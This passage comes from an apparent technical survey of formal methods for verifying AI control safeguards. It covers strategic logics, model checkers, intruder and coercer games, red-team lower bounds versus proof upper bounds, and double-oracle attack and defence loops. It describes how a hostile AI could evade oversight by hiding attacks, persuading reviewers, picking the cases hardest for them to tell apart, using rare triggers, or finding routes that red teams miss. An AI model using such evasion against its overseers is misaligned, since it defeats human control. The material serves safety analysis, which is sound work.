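This value is the degree of "well supervised" at the worst moment on the worst path under the best strategy. A strategy that keeps the degree at 0.6 or more on every path therefore counts as better than one that usually keeps it at 0.9 but allows a path on which it falls to 0.3. A value of 0.6 means that supervision is adequate to degree 0.6 on the analyst's scale. It is not a probability and does not measure how often supervision fails.

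For memoryless strategies, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Generate the rule lists of size at most k whose cost stays within b.
2. For one list, prune the model by deleting every transition in which the people depart from the list.
3. Check whether all the remaining paths satisfy the goal. If they do, answer yes. If not, return to step 2 with the next list, and answer no when none remain.

The access game shows how pruning works, although its combined goal goes slightly beyond the logic's basic formulas. If *access* and *prepared* share the label *on*, the candidates that grant access either wait or stop whenever *on* holds. Pruning with "wait" leaves a path through *prepared* to *harm*, while pruning with "stop" leaves only a path from *access* to *off*, which is safe but useless, so the answer is no. If *prepared* has its own label, the list can include "if *prepared*, stop" above the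 rule for waiting. Pruning then removes every path to *harm*, and the answer is yes.

*A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (Aruta, Malvone and Murano, 2024) describes an earlier NatATL tool that uses the same three steps and tries the smallest k first. The tool therefore finds a simplest winning strategy, and the k at which it succeeds shows how much the safeguard requires of the people who operate it.

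The budget and the degrees do not move the memoryless problem into a harder complexity class than the one it has in NatATL, as the following table shows. "In" marks an upper bound that may not be tight.

| Strategies and bounds | NatATL | HumanATL[F] |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, bounds fixed | in P (polynomial time) | in P |
| Memoryless, bounds vary, one ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ operator | NP-complete | NP-complete |
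| Memoryless, bounds vary, any formula | Δ₂P-complete | Δ₂P-complete |
| With recall, bounds vary | in Δ₃P | in PSPACE |

The NP-completeness result for HumanATL[F] applies to goals that are either true or false. "Polynomial" in the first row can also still mean a very large number of candidate lists. In the proof in *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)* (2025), that number is on the order of (number of symbols)^(k²) × (number of actions)^k. With ten symbols and two actions, this is 40,000 for k = 2 and 8 billion for k = 3. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the enumeration by having a language model propose rule lists, which a model checker accepts or rejects. An accepted list is a winning strategy, but repeated rejections do not prove that people have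 no winning strategy.

The HumanATL[F] tool is also narrower than the logic. In practice it accepts a goal only at degree 1.0, so it rejects partial success. With recall, it explores histories to a depth of 5. The proof guarantees that a depth of (number of states) × 2^(2k²) × (b + 1) is sufficient for one person, which is about 7.9 million for five states, k = 3 and b = 5. Many models will need far less, but a depth of 5 cannot establish safety over long runs in general.

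The paper is also somewhat unclear about what the bounds measure. It defines k as the number of symbols in the conditions, but a worked example counts rules. The proofs add up costs along each path, whereas the tool appears to count each rule's cost only once. For a reviewer who applies one rule a hundred times, the two totals differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Fatigue, error and deception

In all these logics, people carry out their chosen strategy perfectly. A reviewer in HumanATL[F] never skips a rule or misreads a label, and works as well on the last check the budget allows as on the first. Fatigue is represented only as a sudden stop when the budget runs out. An action cannot use more of the budget late in a long shift than it did early on, and rest does not restore the budget. An analyst could add a tiredness level to every state, but five levels would make the model up to five times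 as large.

Modeling human error requires probabilities. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) extends natural strategies to games with chance, in which an analyst could give each check some probability of missing harmful work. The model-checking problem is NP-hard even if the group uses only memoryless strategies without random choices.

Game models can represent some kinds of deception. An AI that hides an attack moves the game to a state that looks harmless, as when *access* and *prepared* look alike. Persuasion is harder to represent. If the AI convinces a reviewer that a warning is a false alarm, the reviewer may still see the warning and remember the rule but not apply it. HumanATL[F] does not represent what people believe, and the extended version of the paper lists knowledge and belief among the topics for future work.

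The choice of k has little empirical support so far. Jamroga and colleagues assume that people handle complex plans badly, but they do not test whether the number of symbols predicts which plans people can follow. The experiments on HumanATL[F] measure running times and agreement with an older tool, and none involves human reviewers.

Control evaluations with real reviewers could supply the missing values. The evaluators could record which situations reviewers confuse, and the analyst would treat these as indistinguishable in the model. The evaluators could also lengthen the instructions until reviewers begin to make mistakes, which would suggest a value for k. Tracking accuracy over a shift could help them find a realistic budget. The share of harmful submissions that reviewers miss would give an error rate for a probabilistic model. The red team should choose the submissions for these measurements,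 because a hostile AI can pick the cases that people find hardest to tell apart, and measurements on ordinary work would overstate reviewers' ability.

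## The size and realism of models checked so far

Researchers have run model checkers on games with tens of millions of states and a hostile player, but these games describe each player with only a few variables. In one of them, from *Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI* (Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk, 2023), the players are AI systems in a proposed kind of network where each person has their own AI module. The modules train on their own data and then share what they have learned, while an intruder tries to keep the results poor.

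### AI modules with an intruder

Each honest module goes through three phases. It gathers up to two units of data, trains a model on them, and shares trained models in a ring, receiving one from the module before it and sending its own to the module after it. A variable records the quality of its trained model as 0, 1 or 2. Proper training raises the quality by one, while too little or too much training lowers it by one. A module can accept or reject an incoming model, depending on that model's quality.

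The study has two kinds of intruder. An impersonator takes the place of one module. It never gathers data or trains, but it can claim any quality for the model it sends, which tricks the next module into accepting it. A man in the middle intercepts the models that honest modules send and passes them on to others. For each kind, Kurpiewski and colleagues check two formulas, in which I is the intruder, k is a quality threshold and the arrow means "if … then":

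φ₁ = ⟨⟨I⟩⟩G (shared → every module's quality is at most k)

φ₂ = ⟨⟨I⟩⟩G (shared → at least one module's quality is at most k)

They use STV, short for StraTegic Verifier, on a server with 96 processors and 991 GB of memory.

| Intruder | Agents | States | Transitions | Time for φ₁ | Time for φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonator | 2 | 886 | 2,007 | under 0.1 s | under 0.1 s |
| Impersonator | 3 | 79,806 | 273,548 | 151 s | 202 s |
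| Impersonator | 4 | 6,538,103 | 29,471,247 | 1.4 h | 1.4 h |
| Impersonator | 5 | 93,581,930 | 623,680,431 | 7.2 h | 7.2 h |
| Man in the middle | 3 | 23,966 | 67,666 | 21 s | 33 s |
| Man in the middle | 4 | 4,798,302 | 20,257,664 | 1.1 h | 1.1 h |
| Man in the middle | 5 | 71,529,973 | 503,249,452 | 5.3 h | 5.6 h |

Building the five-agent impersonator game took another 2.2 hours. With six agents, both versions ran into the time limit of eight hours.

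In every game that STV could finish, φ₁ was false and φ₂ was true. So the intruder has no strategy that is sure to hold every honest module's quality down to k, but it has one that is sure to do this to at least one module. The conference paper gives this interpretation. The preprint by Kurpiewski and colleagues reports the same results but attaches the two interpretations to the wrong formulas. It says that because φ₂ is true, the design guarantees at least one good module, but φ₂ describes something the intruder can achieve.

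Even the correct reading does not give the network a guarantee because, as with the guard and the two doors, one side's lack of a winning strategy does not mean that the other side has one. A guarantee would need a formula about the other side, such as ⟨⟨honest modules⟩⟩F (some honest module's quality is above k), and the experiments include no such formula.

The φ₂ result in the impersonator games may also be weaker than it seems. With two agents there is only one honest module, so the formulas for "every honest module" and "at least one honest module" should agree, but they do not. This may be because the formulas also count the impersonator's own quality, which the impersonator can set to 0. That would make φ₂ true without any effect on the honest modules. The man-in-the-middle games do not show this discrepancy, because even the smallest has two honest modules.

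### How STV gets an answer from two bounds

The intruder in these games sees only its own part of the state, and the exact problem is NP-hard for players with limited sight. STV instead computes two easier answers, which Kurpiewski (2025), in *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams*, a doctoral thesis, describes in detail. The method translates a formula into a lower bound and an upper bound such that

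lower bound true ⇒ formula true ⇒ upper bound true.

The upper bound is the deletion loop's result for a player who sees the full state. The lower bound uses a stricter loop that works on groups of states the player cannot tell apart. Each round, this loop keeps a group only if all its states are acceptable and a single uniform strategy leads from all of them into groups kept so far. If the starting group remains at the end, the choices found along the way form a uniform strategy, and the formula is true.

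The method is inconclusive when the lower bound is false and the upper bound is true. Suppose the same warning light comes on for two faults, and people must cut the power for one and leave it on for the other. The upper bound is true because they would succeed if they could see which fault had occurred, and the lower bound is false because no single response works for both. The lower bound can also be false when a working strategy exists. If people's earlier actions have ruled out one fault, they only need the right response to the other, but the loop still requires a response that works for both.

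Computing the bounds is fast if the group in the formula has only one member. According to Kurpiewski's thesis, the running time is then proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. The intruder is a single player, which helps explain how STV could handle over 600 million transitions.

The bounds also hold for players who remember everything. The study defines the intruder's strategies as memoryless, but a real hostile AI could keep notes. STV's verdicts come from the bounds, so they also apply to an intruder with memory.

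In the AI-module games, the two bounds agreed every time. The method has done much worse on other models. Kurpiewski tested it on randomly generated games. When the groups of states that look the same were small, it gave a conclusive result in 50 per cent of the games with 10 states, 20 per cent of those with 100 and none of those with 1,000. When the groups were larger, it did so in 80 per cent of the games with 10 states and none of those with 100 or 1,000.

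### Voting under coercion

Electronic voting is a more mature application with a hostile player. Kurpiewski models Selene, a voting protocol, together with a coercer who orders people to vote for a particular candidate and wants to find out who disobeyed. The models have two to four voters and up to 596,577 states. Four formulas describe different degrees of success for the coercer, from knowing that somebody disobeyed to identifying a particular person who did.

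Computing the bounds took at most about half a minute for each of the seven models that fit in memory, but the bounds matched in only 10 of the 28 combinations of model and formula. MCMAS, an established exact model checker, solved the two smallest models, with 427 and 16,777 states, and exceeded a two-hour limit on the rest. A model with four voters and two candidates did not fit in 32 GB of memory.

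Kurpiewski also examines negative verdicts, since a coercer with no strategy that always succeeds may still succeed often. In a model with two voters and three candidates, the coercer could identify a voter who had disobeyed in at least 168 of the 378 states (44 per cent) that can occur just after the votes are published. The same caution applies to φ₁ in the AI-module study, where an intruder that cannot guarantee holding every module down might still do so in many runs.

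A different shortcut allows more players. In a simpler voting model, Kurpiewski checks whether one voter can vote as she likes without giving the coercer proof of her vote. With the full model, the check timed out at six voters. He then builds a smaller model that keeps only this voter's view of the system. Checking it takes less than a hundredth of a second, although building it took over an hour for eight voters and timed out for nine. In a version where people may vote again, building the model for 50 voters takes less than a minute. The faster construction relies on voters dealing only with the coercer, not with each other. A similar shortcut might work for AI agents that each deal only with one reviewer, but probably not for agents that can exchange messages.

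### Servers with a limited defence budget

Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli tested their ATL* checker on a model of a company network with five servers, two automated defenders and one attacker. Each state records, among other things, the attacker's location, its access to each server, how suspicious each defender is of each server and what remains of the defenders' shared budget. The checker handled versions with over a million states in under an hour on a computer with 16 GB of memory.

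The checker saves memory by storing whole sets of states as compact logical functions, called binary decision diagrams, instead of listing the states one by one. On an artificial benchmark built around counters, a version of the tool that lists states took more than 27 hours to process nearly 500,000 states, while the compact version processed more than 3 million in under an hour and a half. Long formulas remain a problem even for small models. On a game with about 1,000 states, the programs that translate the goal into an automaton ran out of resources once the formula had 19 nested steps.

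For the server network, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also compute the smallest budget with which the defenders can guarantee their goal in an attack that lasts ten steps. The answer depends on the rule that turns evidence into suspicion:

| Rule for suspicion | Smallest sufficient budget |
|---|---|
| Proportional (scaled risk score) | 10 |
| Aggressive (assume the worst at any critical sign) | 12 |
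| Conservative (weighted risk score) | 14 |
| Diversity (count the kinds of evidence) | 14 |

This result concerns the defenders' side of the game, which is what a safety case needs, and it includes a number an organisation could act on. But the goal, ⟨⟨D₁, D₂⟩⟩FG ¬compromised₁, where D₁ and D₂ are the defenders, is weaker than it sounds, because in a run that ends, "eventually always" only constrains the last state. The attacker could gain full access to the server halfway through and lose it before the end, and the defenders would still meet their goal. The scenario is about stolen data, so winning the server back does not undo the harm. The formula for preventing access would be ⟨⟨D₁, D₂⟩⟩G ¬compromised₁.

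The budgets may also be too low for real defenders because the checker assumes that the defender sees the full state. The model approximates partial sight by making some actions available only when suspicion is high enough, but the defender can still use the true state to choose among the available actions. For example, the defender can inspect exactly the server that the attacker has just entered.

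### A drone pursuit

The HumanATL[F] tool, which searches for short rule lists within an effort budget, comes with a much smaller case study. Aruta and colleagues describe a drone that must carry an object to a rescue zone while a hostile drone pursues it. Each coordinate has four values, which gives 16 positions per drone and at most 256 combined positions. Moving right uses 3 units of the carrier's battery, ascending uses 2 and idling uses 1, and the carrier cannot recharge.

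With a budget of 5, the carrier's winning strategy is to move right if the pursuer is at least 0.5 away and otherwise ascend. One move of each kind uses up the whole budget.

In this worked case, the pursuer follows a single fixed rule, descending whenever the distance is at least 0.5. The tool checks a pruned game containing only the moves that fit both drones' rules. Checking against one pursuer policy is closer to a single run of a control evaluation than to a worst-case guarantee, although Aruta and colleagues present the outcome as a guarantee for the carrier.

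### What the models leave out

None of these models contains language or a trained neural network. The AI-module study represents training as an increasing counter, and the impersonator can lie only by sending a false number from 0 to 2. The impersonator cannot send a model that scores well and behaves badly later. Kurpiewski and colleagues call their results preliminary and say they accept leaving out many details to cover a broad range of interactions.

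Small choices in how the system is modelled can change what the verdict means. According to the study, a module that accepts another's model ends up with the higher of the two qualities, but a comment in the published code gives the average. Under the first rule, a bad incoming model can never lower a module's quality, so the choice of rule largely determines what the intruder can do. The code also, oddly, moves a module whose amount of data is labelled "complete" from undertrained to overtrained in a single step, so only a module with incomplete data can become properly trained.

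Kurpiewski similarly concludes from the thesis as a whole that the precision of the model is about as important as the checking algorithm. He warns that it is easy to write an ATL formula that looks right but does not capture the intended behaviour. The swapped readings in the preprint and the defenders' goal in the server network are both examples, and neither would show up as an error in the computation.

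A model that included language would be far too large to check if it treated every possible message as a separate move. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 letters, compared with 6 × 10⁸ transitions in the five-agent impersonator game. An analyst therefore has to sort an AI's possible outputs into a few classes, such as "sound work" and "harmful work" in the reviewer example. The verdict does not cover outputs that fit none of these classes.

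A safeguard that includes a trained AI monitor raises the same difficulty on the human side of the game. The transition table must specify when the monitor raises an alarm, and analysts usually have to estimate this from tests when the monitor is a neural network that reads free text.

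## Covering every AI strategy versus searching for attacks

When an analyst sorts an AI's possible outputs into a few classes of move, the proof assumes that any attack will fall into one of those classes. A red team doesn't need such a list, but its results depend on its skill and the time it has.

### What each method assumes about the attacker

Adding a few moves to the list can change what the AI player can force. Alur and colleagues give an example in which a process controls a true-or-false variable, x, and its environment sets another, y, in every round. In the first version, the environment can only set y to true or to false. The second version adds two moves, which set y to the value x is about to take or to the opposite value. The same runs are possible in both versions, but the environment can keep x and y equal forever only in the second.

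An analyst who wants to know what an AI can force has to decide whether the AI can react to people's decisions within a round. This choice does not affect what people can guarantee, because ATL already lets the AI reply to each of their moves.

An analyst can also make the opponent too weak by treating its choices as chance. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues, 2014) discusses a virus in a computer network where a layer of barrier nodes protects the uninfected part. A model in which the virus spreads at random with known probabilities gives a single probability that it reaches a given node, but leaves out the possibility that the virus chooses its next node to get through the barrier. The paper therefore models the network as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which one player chooses actions and chance decides the outcomes,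 and looks for the highest and lowest infection probabilities over all the virus's choices. For an untrusted AI, the random model would describe honest mistakes, while the highest probability in the MDP describes an attack.

Fairness conditions weaken an opponent in a different way. In the railway example by Alur and colleagues, the train has no strategy guaranteed to get it through the gate, because the controller can refuse every request. They then add the condition that a controller that keeps receiving requests must sometimes grant one, so the train can succeed by asking repeatedly. This is a reasonable assumption for a working controller, but assuming that an untrusted AI will eventually stop attacking would remove part of the threat that the analysis is supposed to cover.

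The red team's threat assumption is harder to write down. When its attacks fail, the safeguard may be strong, or the red team may have been inexperienced, short of time or unlucky. A deployed AI may also get months of attempts where the red team had weeks. To apply the result to deployment, an organisation has to assume that the deployed AI is no better at attacking than the red team, an assumption that gets riskier as AI systems become more capable.

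### Lower and upper bounds on the worst case

The two methods bound the same number from opposite sides. Let v(σ, τ) be the chance of harm when the safeguard follows strategy σ and the AI follows strategy τ. The worst case for that safeguard is

V(σ) = the largest value of v(σ, τ) over all strategies τ of the AI.

In the game with two routes, a safeguard that always blocks route 1 has V(σ) = 1, because the AI can attack through route 2. A safeguard that blocks a route at random has V(σ) = 1/2.

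A red team that finds the policies τ₁ to τₙ establishes a lower bound:

max(v(σ, τ₁), …, v(σ, τₙ)) ≤ V(σ).

More searching can raise the left side but can never show that the two sides are equal. This makes it risky to compare safeguards by their red-team results. If attacks succeed 2 per cent of the time against one safeguard and 6 per cent against another, the first may still have the higher V(σ), because the red team may have missed that safeguard's weak point.

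The evaluators do not know the values v(σ, τᵢ) exactly either, since they estimate each one from a limited number of runs. A standard formula, the Chernoff bound, gives the number of runs N that will keep an estimate within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ:

N = (ln 2 − ln δ) / (2ε²), rounded up.

Estimating a rate to within one percentage point with 99 per cent confidence requires 26,492 runs. With 200 runs and 95 per cent confidence, the same formula gives a maximum error of almost 10 percentage points, although tighter formulas exist for rates close to zero.

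Picking the most successful of many strategies adds a bias, because the highest estimate is likely to be too high by chance. D'Argenio and colleagues correct for this by requiring all the estimates to be accurate at once. This takes few extra runs per strategy, since the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of strategies. With 4,000 strategies, each needs 67,937 runs. The bias is visible in their experiments on the network virus, where their estimates of the highest infection probability were up to 0.0083 too high but never more than 0.00012 too low.

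A proof works from above. Let V_model(σ) be the worst case inside the formal model. If the model allows everything that the real AI can do, and its safeguard performs no better than the real one, then

V(σ) ≤ V_model(σ).

When a model checker returns a winning strategy σ for ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G safe, V_model(σ) is 0, so under these conditions the real chance of harm is also 0. A model that gives the AI more power than it really has still yields a valid upper bound, though the bound may be too high to be useful. If the model leaves out something the AI can do, the real chance of harm may exceed the bound, and nothing in the computation will show this.

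If the model checker's bound is 0 and a red team causes harm even once under the same safeguard, either the model is wrong or the organisation has not implemented the strategy correctly. No number of failed attacks can prove that the model is right.

### Exhaustive does not mean enumerated

An upper bound has to cover every AI strategy, but a model checker does not list the AI's strategies or the people's. An AI with 4 actions in each of 20 situations has 4²⁰ memoryless strategies, or about 1.1 trillion, and testing a thousand per second would take around 35 years. If the people have 3 moves in each situation, the deletion loop needs only about 5,000 lookups.

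There are far more strategies with memory. Over just three rounds, 20 situations produce 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 possible histories. An AI that can choose among four actions after each history has 4⁸⁴²⁰ strategies, a number with more than 5,000 digits. The same 5,000 lookups cover all of them, because in each state that the loop keeps, people have a move that is safe against every reply, however the AI picks its replies and however much it remembers.

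Testing has no comparable shortcut when the tester knows nothing about how the AI chooses. Suppose an AI misbehaves on exactly one pattern of 20 bits (zeros and ones) and works normally on the other 1,048,575. The probability that 10,000 random tests include the pattern is

1 − (1 − 1/2²⁰)^10,000 ≈ 0.0095,

or about 1 per cent. To have an even chance of seeing the misbehaviour, the tester needs about 727,000 tests. A clean record over 10,000 tests is therefore almost exactly what a tester would expect from this AI.

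How rare the pattern is does not affect model checking. If the model includes the harmful action, the checker allows the AI to take it on any input and determines whether the safeguard can handle it.

A control evaluation also avoids the problem, as long as the rare pattern is in the AI. The red team has replaced the AI with a policy that can attack at any time, so the evaluators do not have to wait for a trigger. But the safeguard may also have a rare weakness. For example, a monitor might catch harmful work in all but one of a million forms. A red team that tried forms at random would do no better than the random tester at finding the one it misses.

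### Directed search and its missing measure of coverage

Whether a red team's directed search beats a random one depends on what the team can learn from a failed attempt. For example, a lock might have 20 on-off switches. If it only opens or stays shut, no method of trying settings is better than any other, and finding the right one takes about half a million attempts on average. If the lock also shows how many switches are in the right position, changing one switch at a time opens it in about 20 attempts. Searching for a weakness in a safeguard is probably somewhere between these two cases, since failed attacks often reveal something about why they failed.

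Statistical model checking lets analysts measure the gain from directed search. It estimates probabilities by simulating runs of a model, without building the full table of states. *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (2014) describes the basic idea for MDPs, which is to draw strategies at random and test each by simulation. An analyst looking for the worst case keeps the strategy with the highest rate of harm. This is close to automated red teaming, except that it attacks a formal model.

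Storing a strategy with memory normally takes an enormous table, with one entry for every history. D'Argenio and colleagues store a single whole number instead. At each step, the program combines this number with the history so far, scrambles the result with a hash function and uses the output to select an action. The same number and history always lead to the same action, so the number defines a strategy. But there are more strategies than hash values, so the method can never produce some of them. *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), which introduced the technique, lists this among its limitations.

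D'Argenio and colleagues separate two reasons why a search may fail: strong attacks may be rare among the possible strategies, and even a strong attack may succeed only some of the time. Suppose a share g of all strategies comes close to the worst case, and a run with one of these causes harm with average probability h. If the program draws M strategies and simulates each N times, the chance of seeing at least one success from a strong strategy is

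(1 − (1 − g)^M) × (1 − (1 − h)^N).

With a budget of 10,000 runs, g = 1/1,000 and h = 1/2, testing 100 strategies 100 times each gives a chance of 9.5 per cent, because the sample probably contains no strong strategy. Testing 2,500 strategies 4 times each raises the chance to 86 per cent.

A searcher does not know g and h in advance, so the "smart sampling" algorithm by D'Argenio and colleagues finds a good division of the budget as it goes:

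1. Divide a first batch of runs evenly between strategies and runs per strategy, to get a rough idea of how often the best strategies succeed.
2. Use this to choose M and N, draw a new set of strategies and keep those that succeed at least once.
3. Test the remaining strategies again, drop the worse half and give their share of the runs to the rest. Repeat this until the estimates are accurate enough.

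On a model of a wireless network protocol, simple sampling needed about 270 million simulations for each result, while smart sampling needed 1.2 million. Smart sampling also works on models much too large for an ordinary model checker. For a model with about 5 × 10¹⁶ states, the researchers could work out from smaller versions that the lowest possible probabilities of two events were 0.5 and 0.75. Smart sampling gave 0.496 and 0.745 within a few minutes.

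Sampling did worse on a protocol in which a network recovers from errors by itself, where the estimates missed the true extreme values by more than the stated margin of error. D'Argenio and colleagues explain that sampling has trouble when very few strategies come close to the optimum. The margin of error applies only to the sampled strategies, and they write that measuring confidence about the true optimum "remains open".

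The result is therefore one-sided, like a red team's. If the program finds a strategy that causes harm more often than some threshold, the statistics are enough to support the claim that such a strategy exists, but if it finds none, they provide no evidence about whether one exists. This is true even though the researchers, unlike a red team, have a complete model of the system.

If many randomly sampled strategies all fail, the share of strategies that would succeed is probably small. But a hostile AI has no reason to choose its strategy at random, and a successful strategy that makes up a trillionth of the total is still dangerous if the AI can find it. A directed search is more likely to find an attack, but its attempts are not a random sample because each depends on earlier results. If it fails, we can't draw the same conclusion about the share of successful strategies, and there is no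 established way to calculate how much of the space the search has ruled out.

Game theorists face the same limit when they measure exploitability, which is how much an ideal opponent could gain against a given strategy. *ApproxED* (2023) builds on an earlier measure for poker and describes an "approximate" version that replaces the ideal opponent with one found through search and reinforcement learning. Sampling error aside, the approximate figure can underestimate exploitability but not overestimate it, because a better opponent might gain more.

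### Alternating attack and defence

After a successful attack, developers can change the safeguard and let the red team try again. This process may never settle if each side only responds to the other's latest move. In the game with two routes, people block route 2 after the AI strikes by it, the AI switches to route 1, people block route 1, and so on forever.

The double-oracle algorithm avoids this cycle by remembering earlier moves. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, developed it for a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent places sensors that the robot cannot detect. Each side commits to a plan before the game starts. An "oracle" here is a procedure that returns the best reply to whatever the other side does, and each player has one. With a safeguard and an AI as the players, the algorithm works as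 follows:

1. Start with a short list of strategies for each side.
2. Solve the small game in which both sides may use only their lists. This gives each side its best random mixture of listed strategies.
3. Among all safeguard strategies, listed or not, find the one that does best against the AI's mixture, and add it to the safeguard's list.
4. Among all AI strategies, find the one that causes the most harm against the safeguard's mixture, and add it to the AI's list.
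5. Return to step 2, and stop when neither list grows.

Let W be the lowest value of V(σ) that any safeguard can achieve, including those that choose at random. The chance of harm found in step 3 is a lower bound on W, because no safeguard can do better against the AI's current mixture. The chance found in step 4 is an upper bound, because it is the worst case for a mixture that people could use. McMahan and colleagues prove that the two bounds eventually meet. If people stop earlier, the gap between the bounds shows how far from optimal their current mixture might be.

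In a small example, an AI can attack by three routes, and the table gives the chance of harm. An attack by route 3 succeeds only a fifth of the time when people don't block it.

| People's move | AI strikes by route 1 | AI strikes by route 2 | AI strikes by route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block route 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Block route 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Block route 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the lists start with "block route 1" and "strike by route 1". The AI's best reply to the block is to strike by route 2, so the algorithm adds that strategy to the AI's list. The people's best reply to that is to block route 2, which the algorithm adds to their list. Both sides now mix routes 1 and 2 equally, and no strategy in the full table does better against either mixture. The algorithm stops with both bounds at 0.5, without adding route 3 to either list.

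If the red team never thinks of route 2, its best known reply to "block route 1" is route 3, and the people respond by adding "block route 3". The process settles on blocking route 1 five times out of six and route 3 otherwise. Against the red team's known attacks, the chance of harm is 1/6, about 17 per cent. Neither list grows any more, so the process appears to have converged, but an AI that uses route 2 succeeds every time because it is never blocked.

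The lower bound is still correct here, because W is 0.5 and the people's replies were exact. The upper bound, which is the one that matters for a safeguard, is wrong because it depends on the attackers' replies being exact. So if rounds of attack and repair stop producing new attacks, this shows that the safeguard is good, but only if the red team would have found the best attack.

An attacker that falls short of the best attack would be less of a problem if the size of the shortfall were known. *Dueling Algorithms* (2011) shows that, for a broad class of games, close-to-optimal strategies can still be computed if replies are always within ε of the best one. A red team has no such ε for its attacks. In the example, the attackers' reply to "block route 1" was 0.8 worse than the best one, and they could not have learned this from their own results.

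Exact best replies are practical to compute in some problems. For the robot, a shortest-path algorithm finds the best route, and the program compares all the sensor placements. In a version with 328 placements, the method finished after 47 rounds in 8.4 seconds, while solving the whole game directly took 104 seconds. Each round adds at most one placement, so the method needed at most 48 of the 328. *Adversarial Structured Prediction for Multivariate Measures* (2017) applies the method to larger games, including one with about 1.3 × 10³¹ entries, too many for any computer to write out. Best replies can still be computed efficiently there because the problem has a special structure.

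Without such structure, researchers usually give up exactness. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) studies a game between an attacker and a defender of a computer system, in which the strategy sets are finite but too large to search completely. It uses reinforcement learning to find the replies. According to *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025), this general approach, called "policy-space response oracles", is widely used in multi-agent learning. Learned replies can be very good, but the proof by McMahan and colleagues does not apply to them.

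Even with exact replies, convergence can take too long. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) shows that the number of rounds is always finite but can grow exponentially in some games.

### What a ranking of guarantees measures

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, rank safety methods by the set of adversarial scenarios that each one covers. An empirical guarantee covers the inputs that somebody has tested, a distributional one covers a stated distribution of inputs, and a universal one covers every value of the AI's action type, meaning every action that the surrounding software accepts. Writing S for the set of scenarios covered, they claim that

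S(empirical) ⊆ S(distributional) ⊆ S(universal).

The paper places red teaming and AI control protocols at the empirical level. The only universal-level method in its table is its own, a proof about the software that carries out an AI's actions.

As an account of coverage, the ranking fits the bounds on V(σ). Tested attacks give a lower bound, and only a claim about every strategy gives an upper bound. The middle level is less clear. Moon and Varshney place training methods such as learning from human feedback there, provided the methods' assumptions hold, but training alone does not bound how often an AI fails. A control evaluation fits this level better in one respect. If the evaluators draw tasks at random from those expected in deployment, the measured failure rate supports a statement about that whole distribution of tasks. The evaluation is then empirical only with respect to the AI's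 policy.

The claim that each set contains the one before it also assumes that everything the AI can do to the outside world passes through the modelled interface, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. A red team working with the real software may find an action that bypasses the interface. The tested set would then include a scenario that the proof does not cover, so the two sets would overlap without either containing the other.

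Moon and Varshney argue that sandboxes are only empirically safe, citing a flaw in the Linux operating system that went unnoticed for almost a decade. But their theorem excludes operating system flaws, which is why they recommend using a sandbox alongside the proof. The Linux flaw therefore counts against any safety claim that relies on the proof alone.

A universal claim can also be about the wrong property. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language with the correct meaning only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the time. A proof based on an incorrect translation could cover every possible action and still not rule out the harm that people had in mind. It would rank the same, because the ranking depends on how many scenarios a claim covers, not on whether its assumptions are true.

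## Memory, statelessness and collusion as information assumptions

A positive ATL verdict also covers strategies the real AI could not carry out because it sees or remembers too little. Standard ATL does not model these limits, and neither does HumanATL[F], which according to Aruta and colleagues makes no assumption about the opponents' behaviour. In the AI-module study by Kurpiewski and colleagues, the opponents "choose freely from their protocols". Logics that require uniform strategies do not restrict the opponents either, because the requirement applies only to the group inside ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩.

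Ignoring the AI's limits is cautious, but it can lead a model checker to reject a sound safeguard. In *Playing Against Opponents With Limited Memory*, Raju, Ehlers and Topcu (2020) give the example of a robot that shares a workspace with a human. The human could block the robot's path forever, so the robot has no winning strategy in a conventional game. They limit what the opponent can see and remember, and assume nothing about its goals. They had a harmless opponent in mind, but this kind of assumption also suits an untrusted AI, because people partly control its information without knowing its goals.

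### Why limited sight may make no difference

If people follow a fixed rule that the AI knows, and nothing in the game is random, the AI can work out in advance where any sequence of its own moves would lead. If some sequence ends in harm, the AI can carry it out without seeing anything, as long as it knows which round it is in. *Games with a Weak Adversary* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2014) uses the fact that, once the other players' strategies are fixed, a blind player who counts steps can construct the same paths as a player with full sight.

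A proof in *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2018) shows how to turn a perfect-information strategy into a uniform one with the same result. The uniform strategy copies the original's actions along the single run they produce and takes an arbitrary fixed action in every other situation.

So hiding the reviewer's screen from the AI does not change the ATL verdict if the AI can count rounds. Limited sight matters when the AI loses count or cannot predict what it does not see. For example, people may choose at random which of two routes to block, or a colleague may react later in a way the AI could not foresee.

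### Three ways to write a limit into the model

The simplest way to limit the AI is to add a reset to the game model that erases the AI's local state, such as stored notes or a half-finished attack. In version 1 of the access game, people could not use the AI safely because stopping in *prepared* came too late. If a reset erases the AI's preparation before its next move, "prepare" leads back to *access*, and people can safely leave access on forever. The reset also makes the model smaller, and the deletion loop still works in polynomial time.

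However, erasing a variable only removes its effect on later transitions. The AI player's strategy in ATL can still depend on the whole history, including facts that the reset should have made the player forget. To model an AI that does not know which round it is in, the analyst has to restrict the player's strategies.

The restricted claim has the form

∃ s ∀ t: if t is uniform, then the run produced by s and t satisfies φ,

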